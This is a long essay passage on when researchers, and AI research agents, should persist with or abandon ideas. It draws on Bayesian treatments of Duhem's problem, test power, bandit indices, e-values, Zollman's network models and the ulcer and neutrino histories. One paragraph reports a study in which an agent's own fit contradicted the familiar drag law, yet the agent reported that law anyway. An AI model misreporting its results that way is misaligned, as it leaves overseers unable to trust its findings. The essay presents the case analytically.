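
### Why it matters what the rival ideas predict

Howson and Urbach took their method from the philosopher Jon Dorling, whose own example was the moon's gradual acceleration. Laplace thought he had derived this acceleration from Newton's theory, but John Couch Adams later found a mistake in his mathematics. An observation that had seemed to strongly support Newton's theory became an anomaly. Astronomers treated it as a minor embarrassment and gave up the assumption that influences such as tidal friction were too small to matter.

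Dorling also used priors of 0.9 for Newton's theory and 0.6 for the assumption about tides. On his figures, the failure lowers the probability of Newton's theory only to 0.897, while that of the assumption about tides falls to 0.003. Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, found that Newton's theory lost so little mainly because nearly every serious rival was just as unable to explain the moon, rather than because its prior was high. He estimated that about 2% of rivals, weighted by plausibility, could explain it.

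His result is easiest to see in odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. Let *r* be the share of rivals that predict the failure without any fault in A. If A is false, suppose that H and its rivals make the failure equally likely. Then the failure multiplies the odds on H by

1 / (1 + *r* × odds on A)

For the moon, *r* is 0.02 and the odds on A are 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, so the odds on Newton's theory shrink by only 3%. When *r* is 1, the formula reduces to the probability that A is false.

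In AI training experiments, *r* is usually close to 1, because the main rival to "this method lowers the loss" is "this method does nothing", which fully predicts a failed run. Suppose the method has a 0.3 prior probability of working and the agent is 60% sure that its code and settings are sound. A failed run multiplies the odds that the method works by 0.4, which lowers the probability to about 0.15. If the agent were 95% sure, the probability would fall to about 0.02. Newton's theory survived its trouble with the moon in large part because hardly any rival explained the moon's motion better, so an agent that cites it to excuse a new method's failure is overlooking an important difference between the two cases.

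### Were the numbers chosen to fit the history?

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, thinks these calculations solve nothing. In *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes* (1996), she compares them to a homework exercise in which one is given a historical verdict and has to find probabilities that lead to it. If scientists swapped Dorling's degrees of belief in the theory and the assumption, they would blame the theory instead, and that would be equally consistent with Bayes' rule.

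Dorling partly defended the verdict by checking whether it survived a change of inputs. With the priors reversed, so that Newton's theory starts at 0.6 and the assumption at 0.9, they end at 0.56 and 0.07, and the failure still counts mainly against the assumption. But Dorling reversed only the priors and kept the claim that few rivals could explain the moon, whereas Mayo's swap reverses both. The check therefore shows that the verdict doesn't depend on the exact priors, but it leaves open whether 2% was a fair estimate.

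Michael Strevens offered a different repair in *The Bayesian Treatment of Auxiliary Hypotheses* (2001). He considered cases where a result bears on H only by showing that H and A are not both true. No likelihoods are then needed, and nobody can accuse the philosopher of picking them to suit. For independent H and A:

P(H | not both) = P(H) × P(not-A) / [1 − P(H) × P(A)]

With priors of 0.9 and 0.6, H falls to 0.78 and A to 0.13, much the same pattern as before. But swapping the two priors now swaps the final probabilities exactly. Strevens's formula removes one set of disputable numbers and makes the answer depend entirely on the other set, the priors. It also ignores any other information in the result, such as 35.83 being fairly near a whole number.

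Mayo herself proposes testing the auxiliary assumptions separately. Her example is the 1919 eclipse expeditions, which measured how far the sun bends starlight. One set of results disagreed with Einstein's prediction, and Arthur Eddington blamed a distorted mirror. Eddington was known to favour Einstein, which made his opponents more suspicious. The evidence that counted was a detailed analysis of the data, which pointed to the mirror and which people could check whatever they thought of relativity. Mayo adds that an anomaly may leave the matter open. Lack of good evidence that the tides were negligible is a reason not to blame Newton's theory, but it isn't evidence that the tides were responsible, and assigning a posterior of 0.003 treats it as if it were.

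She seems right that no one should settle a dispute about a mirror by comparing degrees of belief. But separate tests of this kind also fit into the calculation, because an agent needs them to justify raising P(A) from 0.6 to 0.95. In the training example, that increase changes the method from worth another look to almost ruled out.

### Weak tests and repeated failures

Some experiments could hardly have supported or refuted the idea, whatever their result. The notes in *Elements and Atoms* give an example from Prout's data. If his analyses were accurate to within 1%, which was good for the time, the weight he calculated from them for potassium could be anywhere from 39 to 41 times hydrogen's, a range too wide to show whether it was a whole multiple.

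Statisticians describe this with the power of a test, the probability that it detects an effect that is really there. The false-positive rate is the probability that it reports an effect when there is none. A null result, one that finds no effect, multiplies the odds on the idea by

(1 − power) / (1 − false-positive rate)

If an idea has a 0.3 prior probability of being right and the experiment has a false-positive rate of 0.05, one null result lowers that probability to 0.21 when the experiment's power is 0.4, and to 0.04 when its power is 0.9. About five independent null results at the lower power reduce the probability as much as one at the higher power.

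The lower figure is realistic for AI experiments. The loss of the 300-million-parameter model described earlier varied by about 0.008 between seeds. If an agent hopes for a gain of 0.010, one run of each recipe, judged at the usual 5% level, would detect a gain of that size about one time in five, so an agent that drops the method after a single pair of runs has learned very little about it. Three seeds per recipe raise the power to a little under one half, and ten raise it to nearly nine in ten.

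Weak tests can add up. Three independent nulls at power 0.4 lower the probability that an idea is right from 0.3 to about 0.10, and ten would lower it below 0.01. But independence is a strong assumption when an agent reuses the same code. Suppose there is a 30% chance that every run shares a bug that hides any effect. The probability is then still 0.18 after three nulls and 0.15 after ten. Runs after the first few add little because a bug would also produce a string of nulls.

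Suppose that after three null results the agent plants a known effect in the data and confirms that its code finds it. If this lowers the chance of a hidden bug to 3%, the probability that the idea works drops to about 0.11. The agent learns more from this check than from seven more runs of the suspect code, and the check probably takes much less work. Agents and people who respond to a failure by running the same thing again would often learn more from a check like this.

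### What the next experiment is worth

The simplest rule for deciding whether to continue is to consider only the next experiment. The agent weighs the chance and value of success against the cost, as in the earlier example of the $50 reruns, and then compares the result with the best other use of the money.

Suppose three weak null results have left a method with a 0.10 chance of working, and that it would save $5,000 if it works. A better test with power 0.9 costs $200. Ignoring false alarms, the test has a 0.10 × 0.9 = 0.09 chance of success, so its expected value is $450, or $250 after its cost. A rival idea has a 0.3 chance of being right but would save only $2,000. Testing it, also with power 0.9 and at a cost of $200, has an expected value of $340 after the cost. Both tests are worth running, but an overseer who can afford only one should test the rival idea.

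Money already spent should not affect this comparison. If the overseer has spent $3,000 on the old method, that money is gone whichever test comes next, and subtracting it from both options still leaves the rival $90 ahead. Economists call such spending a sunk cost, and managers who know the argument often let sunk costs influence their decisions anyway.

Two sensible reasons to continue can look like honouring sunk costs. The first is that past work may have produced code or data that lowers the cost of the next test, and the calculation should include that saving. The second is that a project that was not worth starting can still be worth finishing. A $1,000 project with an expected return of $600 is not worth starting, but once $700 has been spent, it is worth spending the last $300 if the expected return is still $600. Past failures also matter, but only insofar as they change the estimate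 of what will happen next.

The one-step rule can make an agent stop too soon. Suppose an idea has a 10% chance of being right. A full-scale trial costs $1,000 and would return $8,000 if the idea is right, so running it now loses $200 on average. A small pilot costs $100 and earns nothing by itself. Judged one step at a time, neither is worth running. But suppose the pilot comes out positive 90% of the time if the idea is right and 10% of the time if it is wrong. The pilot then has an 18% chance of being positive, and a positive result raises the chance that the idea is right to 50%, which makes the full trial worth $3,000 on average. Running the pilot and continuing only if it is positive is therefore worth 0.18 × $3,000 − $100, or $440. The pilot is worth running because its result could change what the agent does next.

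### Bandits and the Gittins index

Mathematicians study longer sequences of such choices as bandit problems, named after slot machines. In the two-armed version, a player repeatedly chooses between two machines with unknown chances of paying out. Each play may pay out, and it also teaches the player about that machine. A player who always picks the machine that looks better may never learn that the other pays out more often, but testing the other means giving up likely winnings now. In Kevin Zollman's models of research communities, which the next section covers, scientists face this kind of choice.

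For a single player, John Gittins and David Jones found a neat solution in the 1970s. Each machine gets a number, now called its Gittins index, and the best policy is always to play the machine with the highest one. The index is the sure payment per play that would make the player indifferent between taking that payment forever and playing the uncertain machine with the freedom to switch to the payment at any time. Formally, it is the largest value, over all rules for when to stop, of

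expected discounted winnings before stopping / expected discounted number of plays before stopping

"Discounted" means that winnings count for less the later they arrive. Take a machine that pays $1 or nothing, about which the player knows nothing (every payout rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start). If each play counts for 90% of the one before, the figures after a run of failures are:

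| Failures so far | Expected payout of next play | Gittins index |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

Suppose the other machine is known to pay 0.45 on average. A player who looks only one step ahead leaves the uncertain machine after its first failure, because its expected payout is then 0.33. A player who uses the Gittins index tries once more, because the index is still 0.50, and leaves after the second failure. The difference between the last two columns is the value of being able to act on good results. It grows as later plays count for more. If each play counts for 99% as much as the one before, an untried machine has an index of about 0.87.

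This argument gives a precise reason to persist longer than the immediate odds would justify, and a precise point at which to stop. It doesn't guarantee the right answer. The player above abandons a machine after two unlucky failures, even though it may pay 0.8, and never finds out because the known machine gives no reason to go back. The policy leaves this risk in place because removing it would lose more winnings than it would save.

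Research fits the theorem only loosely. Gittins and Jones assumed that playing one machine reveals nothing about the others and that switching machines carries no penalty. But a failed training run may well cast doubt on three related methods, and an agent that changes direction has to load new code and forget much of what it was doing. New directions also turn up during the work, often because an experiment failed. The index is therefore no longer guaranteed to be optimal. It still helps to ask what the agent would do differently after a good result, and how much time it would have left to use that result.

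### Stopping rules for an agent that keeps looking

An agent that can always run one more test also risks accepting a useless idea by chance. If it repeatedly tests such an idea at a 5% false-positive rate until one test succeeds, it has a better than even chance of getting a false positive within fourteen tries. Ordinary significance levels assume that the number of tests was fixed in advance.

Sequential tests drop that assumption, and many recent ones use e-values. An e-value is a nonnegative number calculated from the data so that its average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis (usually "there is no effect") is true. It is like the money a gambler has after betting $1 against the null hypothesis at fair odds. If the null is true, the gambler can't expect to make money. If the gambler bets the whole amount again each time, at odds that are fair given the results so far, the winnings multiply.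 Jean Ville proved in 1939 that if the null is true, the chance of ever multiplying the original stake by 20 is at most 1 in 20. An agent that claims a discovery only when its e-value reaches 20 can therefore check after every test, and stop or continue as it likes, with at most a 5% risk of a false discovery.

With the earlier figures of 0.4 for power and 0.05 for the false-positive rate, a positive result has an e-value of 0.4/0.05, or 8, and a null has 0.6/0.95, or about 0.63. Two early nulls count against the idea but don't rule it out, because two positives after them bring the product to 0.63 × 0.63 × 8 × 8, or about 25, which is past the threshold of 20.

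The same method can limit the risk of giving up on a true idea. The bet is now against the hypothesis that there is an effect large enough for this test to detect with probability 0.4. Each null multiplies the stake by 0.95/0.6, about 1.58, and each positive divides it by 8. It takes seven nulls in a row to reach 20, or two if the power is 0.9. An overseer could set such a threshold before the first run to get a stopping point with a known error rate, though a shared bug would invalidate the guarantee here as well.

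*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin et al., 2025) describes POPPER, a system that uses language model agents and e-values to test hypotheses. Given a hypothesis such as "this gene regulates that immune signal", one agent identifies something measurable that should follow from it and designs a test. Another agent runs the test on existing data and returns a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no effect. The system converts each p-value into an e-value and multiplies the e-values together. If the product reaches the threshold, which is 10 for a permitted error rate of 10%, POPPER accepts the hypothesis. Otherwise it designs another test, up to a set limit.

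A common formula for converting a p-value to an e-value is e = 1/(2√p). A p-value of 0.01 becomes 5, so two such results multiply to 25, which is enough. A p-value of 0.25 becomes 1 and leaves the total unchanged, while a p-value of 1, the worst possible result, halves it. Huang and colleagues report that POPPER validated complex biological hypotheses as well as human scientists did, in about a tenth of the time.

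POPPER's guarantee limits how often the system accepts a false hypothesis, but not how often a true one runs out of tests before it is validated, which is the error that matters when deciding whether to give up. That error will happen regularly if the tests are weak or if the agent derives implications that don't really follow from the hypothesis. "Not validated" therefore means that the evidence fell short, and an overseer who reads it as "refuted" is making the mistake that calculating power was supposed to prevent.

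### Priors and ideas nobody has listed

All these methods start from numbers that someone must supply. *The Duhem Problem* objects that 0.9 was an English estimate of Prout's hypothesis, that Continental chemists were always sceptical, and that confidence in the hypothesis came from the same kind of measurements that Howson and Urbach readily doubted. If so, H and A were not independent, and a failure that discredits the measurements should also weaken the support for H.

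An AI research agent's prior is hard even to determine. In *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?*, Chauhan (2026) gave a language-model agent data from simulated worlds whose laws differ slightly from familiar physics. In one run, the drag on a moving object grew as its speed to the power 1.6. The agent's own fit gave an exponent of about 1.54, but it reported the familiar law, in which drag is proportional to speed, because that law was simpler. By Bayes' rule, this is defensible if the agent's prior odds on the familiar law outweighed the evidence from its fit. Chauhan doesn't claim to be able to read a model's prior, so nobody can say whether they did. The wrong law also passed the study's test of prediction on new data, another case of a test too weak to separate two ideas. This was a single run in an unfinished study, so it illustrates the difficulty but is weaker evidence of how often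 agents behave this way.

An overseer can ask the agent to state, before each experiment, how likely it thinks the experiment is to succeed. The stated number may not match whatever drives the agent's choices, but the overseer can compare it with later results. Over many experiments, the comparison will show that an agent whose "30%" ideas work 5% of the time is overconfident.

Nobody can keep such a record for ideas that nobody has thought of. Bayes' rule requires the probability of the result if H is false, and "H is false" includes every alternative anyone might propose. Mayo calls this the catchall. The philosopher Wesley Salmon, whom she quotes, thought its likelihood was impossible to estimate because "we would have to predict the future course of the history of science". He suggested comparing only theories already proposed, since the term containing the catchall's likelihood cancels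 when one posterior is divided by another. This comparison can help an overseer choose between two directions, but it can't show that both are wrong.

It is sensible for an agent to reserve some probability for explanations it hasn't listed, but it has no basis for estimating how likely a result is under them. Suppose it reserves 10%, then sees a result with a probability of 0.001 under every listed explanation. The probability of the unlisted explanations rises to 85% if the agent guesses that the result has a probability of 0.05 under them, but stays at 10% if it guesses 0.001. King lists inventing concepts that a system's designers never specified among the unresolved problems of automated discovery. Prout's contemporaries argued over whether the hypothesis or the measurement of chlorine was wrong, and no choice of priors for those two explanations would have led them to isotopes.

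## Models of research communities with stubborn members

A researcher who follows the calculations in the previous section drops an idea once something else offers a better return. If everyone in a field does the same calculation from the same evidence, they all drop the idea together, and nobody produces the results that might show they were wrong. A rule that is sensible for each researcher can therefore be bad for the group. Philosophers have studied this conflict with mathematical models, many of them computer simulations in which some scientists are stubborn or poorly informed.

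### Dividing the work

Suppose ten scientists want to solve a problem, and exactly one of two approaches can solve it. They all agree that there is a 70% chance it is the first approach and a 30% chance it is the second. Anyone working on the right approach has a 30% chance of success, independently of the others. If all ten work on the first approach, the chance that somebody solves the problem is 68%. If four work on the second approach instead, the chance rises to 85%, because the last few people on the first approach added little.

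A scientist who only wants to be on the right approach will never volunteer to be one of the four on the less likely one. The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued that the desire for fame can help, according to the lecture slides *Network Models in Philosophy of Science* (2013). In the example, someone who shares the likelier approach with nine others has about a 7% chance of getting the credit, but would have a 9% chance if they switched to the other approach alone. If scientists keep switching for this reason, eight end up on the likelier approach and two on the other, and the group's chance of success is 81%. Michael Strevens made a similar case for the priority rule, the custom of crediting a discovery to whoever makes it first.

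Nobody in this example is stubborn, since the two scientists on the less likely approach agree with everyone else about the odds. AI agents, however, have no fame to gain from choosing that approach, so an overseer who wants them to divide the work this way probably has to assign agents to each approach.

### Zollman's model

The scientists in the example know the odds from the start. Zollman (2007) simulated scientists who have to learn them, and whose choices determine what evidence they get. Each faces a bandit problem with two methods. The old method is known to work 50% of the time. The new one actually works 50.1% of the time, but the scientists know only that its success rate is either 50.1% or 49.9%. Each starts with a random degree of belief that the new method is the better one. Every round then has three steps:

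1. Each scientist picks the method they currently think is better and tries it 1,000 times.
2. They see their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to.
3. They update their belief by Bayes' rule.

Trying the old method reveals nothing about the new one, so the group never discovers its mistake if everyone switches to the old one.

Zollman compared groups of three to ten scientists in different networks. In a "complete" network everyone sees everyone's results, while in a "cycle" each scientist sees only those of two neighbours. The complete network settled faster, but the cycle settled on the better method more often. Across every possible network of six scientists, he also found that more connections made the group faster but less reliable.

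Bad luck can easily mislead these scientists, because the new method yields only one extra success per 1,000 tries on average, while chance typically moves the count by about 16. Suppose ten scientists all start out 60% confident in the new method. Under Bayes' rule, each switches if the results they have seen fall about 51 successes short of half the tries. In the first round, one scientist's 1,000 tries will almost never fall that far short, but the group's combined 10,000 tries will about 11% of the time. In a complete network, all ten then switch at once. In a cycle, each scientist sees 3,000 tries and has about a 2.5% chance of switching in the first round, and those who don't switch keep testing.

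Sharing results makes each scientist more reliable. A scientist who starts with 60% confidence in the new method and works alone will eventually abandon it, mistakenly, about 62% of the time. Ten who share everything make this mistake a little over half the time, but they all make it together. If the ten work alone, the chance that all of them abandon the method is below 1%, so at least one almost always still has evidence that could correct the others, provided they eventually talk.

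In 2010 Zollman added stubbornness to the model by treating a scientist's starting belief about a method like a record of imaginary earlier tries. A longer record makes the belief harder to change. Suppose two scientists both expect a method to work half the time, but one's belief is based on 4 imaginary tries and the other's on 4,000. If the method then works in 470 of 1,000 real tries, the first scientist lowers the estimate to 0.470 and the second only to 0.494.

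Zollman simulated seven scientists for 10,000 rounds, giving each a random starting record of imaginary successes and failures for each method. When the maximum was four of each, the cycle did best and the complete network worst. As he raised the maximum, the complete network improved and the cycle got worse. The two were nearly equal at a maximum of about 3,000, and the complete network was far better well beyond that. Stubborn scientists in a cycle often still disagreed when the simulation ended, because too little evidence reached them to overcome their starting beliefs.

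Either sparse communication or stubbornness can help a group, but the two together can keep it from settling on one view. Zollman concluded that a group needs "transient diversity", meaning disagreement that lasts long enough for a fair test and then ends. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many other ways of improving group decisions work because they also maintain this diversity. Popper valued some dogmatism but didn't say how much. In these simulations, the useful amount depends on how freely scientists share results.

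### When less communication helps

The benefit of sparse communication mostly disappears on problems easier than the very hard one Zollman chose. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran his 2007 model with a wider range of settings, using at least 10,000 simulations for each. With ten scientists and a new method that works 51% of the time, the cycle's advantage was less than two percentage points. At 52.5% and above it was zero.

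Larger groups also gain little from limiting communication. With 100 scientists and Zollman's original success rates, the complete network found the better method in 99.12% of simulations and the cycle in 100%, but the complete network took 20 rounds on average and the cycle took 1,977. Avoiding an error that happens less than 1% of the time rarely justifies such a long delay.

We can place the earlier training example on this scale by comparing the real difference with the luck in one test. In Zollman's original setting, the difference is 1 success and the luck is about 16. The difference rises to 10 successes at 51% and 25 at 52.5%. An agent hoping to lower the loss by 0.010, when runs vary by 0.008 between seeds, falls between those last two settings, where communication made almost no difference. An agent looking for a gain of 0.0005 is close to Zollman's original setting. Training runs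 differ from slot machines, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests overseers should worry about agents sharing results too freely mainly when the gains are very small compared with the noise.

Rosenstock and colleagues also point out that it would be odd to withhold data from scientists precisely when good data is scarce. They would rather have some scientists keep testing both methods, or have the field require more data before anyone abandons a method. Both remedies let everyone see all the results. The second resembles the stopping thresholds in the previous section, but applies to a whole community.

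### Biased beliefs and independent choices

Some philosophers doubt that science needs stubborn members to keep several ideas under study. Scientists already read more work by people who share their approach, so discouraging results from one group don't reach everyone at once. Funders can also pay for rival projects. Stubbornness also causes problems that Zollman's model leaves out, such as public confusion when experts defend a position the evidence no longer supports. Even a usefully stubborn scientist must give up eventually, or the disagreement never ends.

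*Confirmation Bias and Group Leaning* (2026) tests a more familiar kind of stubbornness, dismissing evidence that conflicts with one's existing beliefs. Scientists in this version of Zollman's model always accept their own results but may ignore a colleague's if it seems unlikely. For example, a scientist who thought a result had a 5% chance might accept it 22% of the time under mild bias, or 5% of the time under stronger bias. Biased groups agreed on the better method more often than unbiased groups, but they took longer and gained little on easy problems.

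The modellers then made scientists ignore every result they considered too unlikely. Groups now often split into permanent camps, and as the bias grew, fewer scientists ended up with the right belief. The outcome depended on whether scientists still had some chance of accepting surprising results. In practice, permanent and temporary splits may be hard to tell apart, because a group that would agree after thousands of rounds looks just as divided until then. Zollman reached a similar conclusion in later work on biased communities, which can outperform unbiased ones but can perform abysmally after small changes in who talks to whom.

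In all these simulations, scientists work on whatever they believe is best, so they keep testing an unpopular method only if they still believe in it. *The Mix Matters*, by Justin, Šešelja and colleagues, models what scientists believe separately from how they choose what to test. Its scientists share data and update on it, then tell each other how confident they are. "Conciliatory" scientists move their confidence towards their colleagues', while "steadfast" ones do not. The model also varies how scientists choose what to test next, with some always picking the method they think best and others exploring more widely.

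Groups of steadfast scientists did better than conciliatory groups when everyone tested only their favourite method, but conciliation did no harm when scientists also explored other methods. Justin and colleagues argue that defenders of stubbornness have often confused believing in a method with continuing to test it. An overseer who can tell an agent what to test has little need to make the agent's beliefs stubborn.

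### Many copies of one AI model

Zollman's model describes human scientists, so applying it to AI agents requires inference. Copies of one language model have the same training and therefore probably similar priors. If they also read about the same failed experiment in a shared log, they are likely to blame the same cause and drop the same ideas. Ten agents who agree that an idea won't work may then provide little more evidence than one.

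Keeping the copies apart helps only if they start out willing to try the idea. The ten scientists who all began 60% confident were effectively copies of each other, and isolation protected them because they had different luck. If they had all begun at 40%, none of them would ever have tried the new method in the 2007 model, however little they talked. Stubbornness wouldn't have helped, since they would all have been stubborn about the same thing. Zollman's stubborn scientists were useful because their starting beliefs were random, so some favored each method. With copies, an overseer would have to create that difference by assigning directions or by giving the agents different instructions and background reading.

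Some measurements support the worry about similar starting points. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) tested ways of getting varied product ideas from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Diversity fell sharply when each idea came from a separate session, probably because each new session starts with the idea the model is most likely to generate, while in a longer session the model has its earlier suggestions in context. Giving the model different personas helped, but people working without AI still produced the most varied ideas.

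The largest measurement comes from *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (Tang and Yang, 2026), which collected 219,655 research ideas from five language models in five harnesses, across 155 research areas. Each agent started from five published papers and was told to propose something novel. Tang and Yang represented each idea's meaning as a list of numbers and measured the average distance between ideas in the same area. The average was 0.554 for AI ideas and 0.599 for human papers, so the AI ideas were 7.5% closer together. The pattern held in 11 of 12 fields, all except mathematics.

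Using different models increased the variety of ideas only a little. Ideas from two different models were 0.570 apart on average, still closer together than the human papers. GPT-5.4, the only proprietary model in the study, had the narrowest range of the five, at 0.518. The agents mostly varied the method and kept the same problem. About 90% of their ideas included a method missing from the starting papers, but only 10.5% included a new research question.

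The comparison is somewhat uneven because the human papers came from many people with different training and equipment, while each agent began with the same kind of short reading list. Tang and Yang also measured what agents propose, not what they abandon after a failure. Their results make it more plausible that copies would drop the same ideas, but the main support for that claim is still the reasoning from Zollman's model.

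Training can reduce this concentration. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) reports training a small language model to propose more original research. The model's score for covering different types of research rose from 0.738 to 0.943, where 1 means an even spread.

Evidence on whether agents should talk to each other is mixed. According to *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026), some ways of arranging discussion among agents make them converge too early. But *Exploring Design of Multi-Agent LLM Dialogues for Research Ideation* (2025) found that more agents, longer discussions and more varied personas made research ideas more diverse. Both papers study discussion of proposals, whereas the scientists in Zollman's model share experimental results, so neither tests his model directly.

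### Does variety improve the results?

Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025), in *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, studied 11,000 attempts by AI agents at machine-learning competitions. They measured how varied the types of model were in the first five solutions each agent planned. Agents with more varied plans won medals more often, with a correlation of 0.57. The correlation alone is weak evidence that variety helps, because the stronger language models also had more varied plans and may have won for other reasons.

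Better evidence comes from a controlled experiment in which researchers ran one language model, DeepSeek R1, on 22 competitions in two harnesses. In one condition, they removed the instructions that encouraged variety and asked the agent for similar ideas instead. The share of tasks on which the agent's first five plans used at most two types of model rose from about 40% to 70%. The medal rate fell from 45.5% to 38.6% in one harness and from 47.0% to 38.6% in the other.

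About half of that fall came from just two competitions, both on rewriting text in a standard form. The less varied agents kept trying to use the same language model, T5, and kept running out of time. Agents with the normal instructions sometimes failed with T5 too, but they had other plans that worked. The failures showed only that these agents couldn't get T5 to run, not that it was a bad idea for the task. Variety helped here because agents had other plans to fall back on when they implemented one badly, and Audran-Reiss and colleagues expect that benefit to shrink as agents become better programmers.

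The experiment varied the plans of single agents, not of a community, and the changed instructions may have affected more than the variety of those plans. It is still direct evidence that an agent can do worse by repeating one failing approach. I infer that an overseer running ten copies that all favour T5 could reasonably expect the same problem on a larger scale.

Other work suggests that the benefit of exploring widely depends on the task. *FML-bench* (2025), a machine-learning research benchmark, found that agents that explored more widely tended to do better. A larger study under the same name, *FML-bench* (2026), compared six agents on 18 tasks, all given the same tools, and found no significant link between the variety of their solutions and their final performance. Building on the best solution so far tended to work better when improvements were easy to find, and broader search when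 they were rare. Rosenstock and colleagues likewise found that the structure of a community matters mainly on hard problems. An overseer whose agents are all stuck therefore has more reason to spread them across different directions than one whose agents are still making steady progress.

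## Four historical cases of persistence

In Zollman's simulations, a run of misleading results can lead a whole community to abandon the better method. He thought this had happened in 1954, when a large American study persuaded doctors that bacteria do not cause stomach ulcers. Historians now doubt part of that story, but doctors did neglect the bacterial explanation, which was correct. In the 1960s, two scientists got a result that contradicted their prediction, and they kept working on it for more than thirty years until it was explained. A physicist of the same period defended a false claim for three decades, until he died. Supporters of the leading theory of Alzheimer's disease have persisted for about as long, and nobody yet knows whether they are right.

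### Bacteria in the stomach

Microscopists saw bacteria in stomach ulcers as early as 1875, and some doctors suspected that bacteria caused the disease. Others blamed stomach acid. *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann, 2021) describes how supporters of the bacterial theory spent decades on the wrong microbes. Edward Rosenow, for example, blamed streptococci that he thought spread from infected teeth and tonsils, but other researchers could not reproduce his results. In 1940, Freedberg and Barron did find spiral bacteria in about 40% of the stomach specimens they examined, but their study was small and hardly anyone followed it up.

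In 1954 Eddy Palmer, a prominent American gastroenterologist, reported on stomach tissue from 1,180 people. About a fifth of them were healthy and the rest had stomach complaints. He found no bacteria in any of the tissue.

Palmer had stained the tissue with hematoxylin and eosin. According to Šešelja and Straßer's *Heuristic Reevaluation of the Bacterial Hypothesis of Peptic Ulcer Disease*, this stain is excellent for showing tissue structure, but the researchers who later demonstrated the bacteria used a silver stain. Freedberg and Barron had already warned that Palmer's kind of stain was unsuitable, and Palmer cited their paper.

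The study's size made it persuasive, but a large sample could not make up for a method that missed the bacteria. Probably more than half the population carried the bacterium at the time, which would be about 590 of Palmer's subjects. If his method had detected even one infection in a hundred, the chance of missing all 590 would have been below 0.3%. So each test had almost no power to detect an infection, and the null results should have barely changed the odds on the bacterial theory. Palmer could have found the fault by testing his stain on one stomach already known to contain the bacteria. The stain is the most likely reason he found no bacteria, but this isn't proven, since he may have seen something and discounted it.

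Most researchers had abandoned the bacterial theory of ulcers before Palmer published the study that is usually said to have ended it. Radomski and colleagues searched English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953, the decade before Palmer's study. Only four of the 162 papers they analysed mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and three of those just listed them among other causes. The word "acid", or a word containing it, appeared in 145. The search missed papers in other languages and any that the database had mislabelled, but the gap is too large for these omissions to matter much.

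They had other reasons. Treatments that reduced acid helped patients, and cutting the nerve that controls acid secretion remained the most reliable treatment until the late 1970s. Ulcers also became far more common among soldiers during World War II, which made stress look like a cause. A doctor in 1950 could therefore reasonably believe that acid mattered most. But Šešelja and Straßer argue that the bacterial theory was worth pursuing, because its supporters had answers to the main objections and experiments left to do, such as repeating Palmer's study with a silver stain.

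Some researchers continued to see bacteria in the stomach but assumed they had arrived after the ulcer formed or by accident. In the mid-1970s, a British team found them in 80% of its gastric ulcer specimens but failed to grow them. A Greek doctor named Lykoudis treated ulcer patients with antibiotics. According to the lecture slides *Communication and Diversity* (2014), his colleagues shunned him and he had to pay a fine.

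Robin Warren, a pathologist in Australia, began noticing the bacteria in 1979, and Barry Marshall, a young doctor, joined him two years later. In 1982 they took samples from 100 patients and tried to grow the bacteria. The first 34 attempts failed because the laboratory threw its culture plates away after two days. The plates from the 35th patient stayed in the incubator over a long Easter weekend, and colonies appeared. Marshall and Warren reported in *Unidentified curved bacilli in the stomach of patients with gastritis* (1984) that 58 of the 100 patients had the bacteria, including almost all of those with ulcers and all 13 of those with duodenal ulcers.

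This was still only a correlation. A conference that accepted 90% of submissions had turned down Marshall and Warren's first paper. Unlike the acid theory, the bacterial theory predicted that killing the bacteria would cure the ulcer for good. The first trials of this prediction also gave weak results, because the drugs cleared the infection in only about a quarter of patients. Trials with better drug combinations confirmed the prediction, and Marshall and Warren received a Nobel Prize in 2005.

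Because the theory was dropped, for perhaps thirty years patients had surgery or took acid-reducing drugs for an infection that antibiotics could have cured. Thirty years may be too high an estimate, since the techniques for growing such bacteria became widely known only in the late 1970s. The case also fits Zollman's model poorly, because researchers had already abandoned the theory before Palmer's result. Šešelja and Straßer draw the opposite lesson about communication. They think too little information reached the people who needed it, and the warning about the stain is a good example.

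### The missing neutrinos

In 1964, the theorist John Bahcall and the chemist Raymond Davis set out to test whether nuclear fusion powers the sun. Fusion should produce huge numbers of neutrinos, particles with almost no mass that pass through nearly everything. Bahcall calculated how many should reach the earth. Davis filled a tank in a South Dakota gold mine with about 600 tonnes of dry-cleaning fluid, which contains chlorine. Very occasionally a neutrino turns a chlorine atom into a radioactive argon atom. Every few weeks Davis flushed out the argon and counted the atoms as they decayed.

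In 1968 Raymond Davis reported detecting only about a third of the neutrinos that Bahcall had predicted. According to the National Science and Technology Medals Foundation, either the pair had made a mistake or neutrinos did not behave as physicists supposed.

There was good reason to doubt both Davis's measurement and Bahcall's prediction. Davis claimed to find a few dozen argon atoms in a tank the size of a swimming pool, and he could easily have missed most of the atoms there. Bahcall's prediction depended on the temperature at the centre of the sun, which nobody could measure. The sun's output of the neutrinos that Davis's tank mostly detected rises with roughly the 25th power of that temperature, so a core a few per cent cooler than Bahcall thought would explain the shortage. In 1969 Vladimir Gribov and Bruno Pontecorvo suggested that some neutrinos might change type on the way from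 the sun and so escape detection, because Davis's tank responded to only one type. Most physicists thought this unlikely, because the accepted theory gave neutrinos no mass, and massless neutrinos could not change type in this way.

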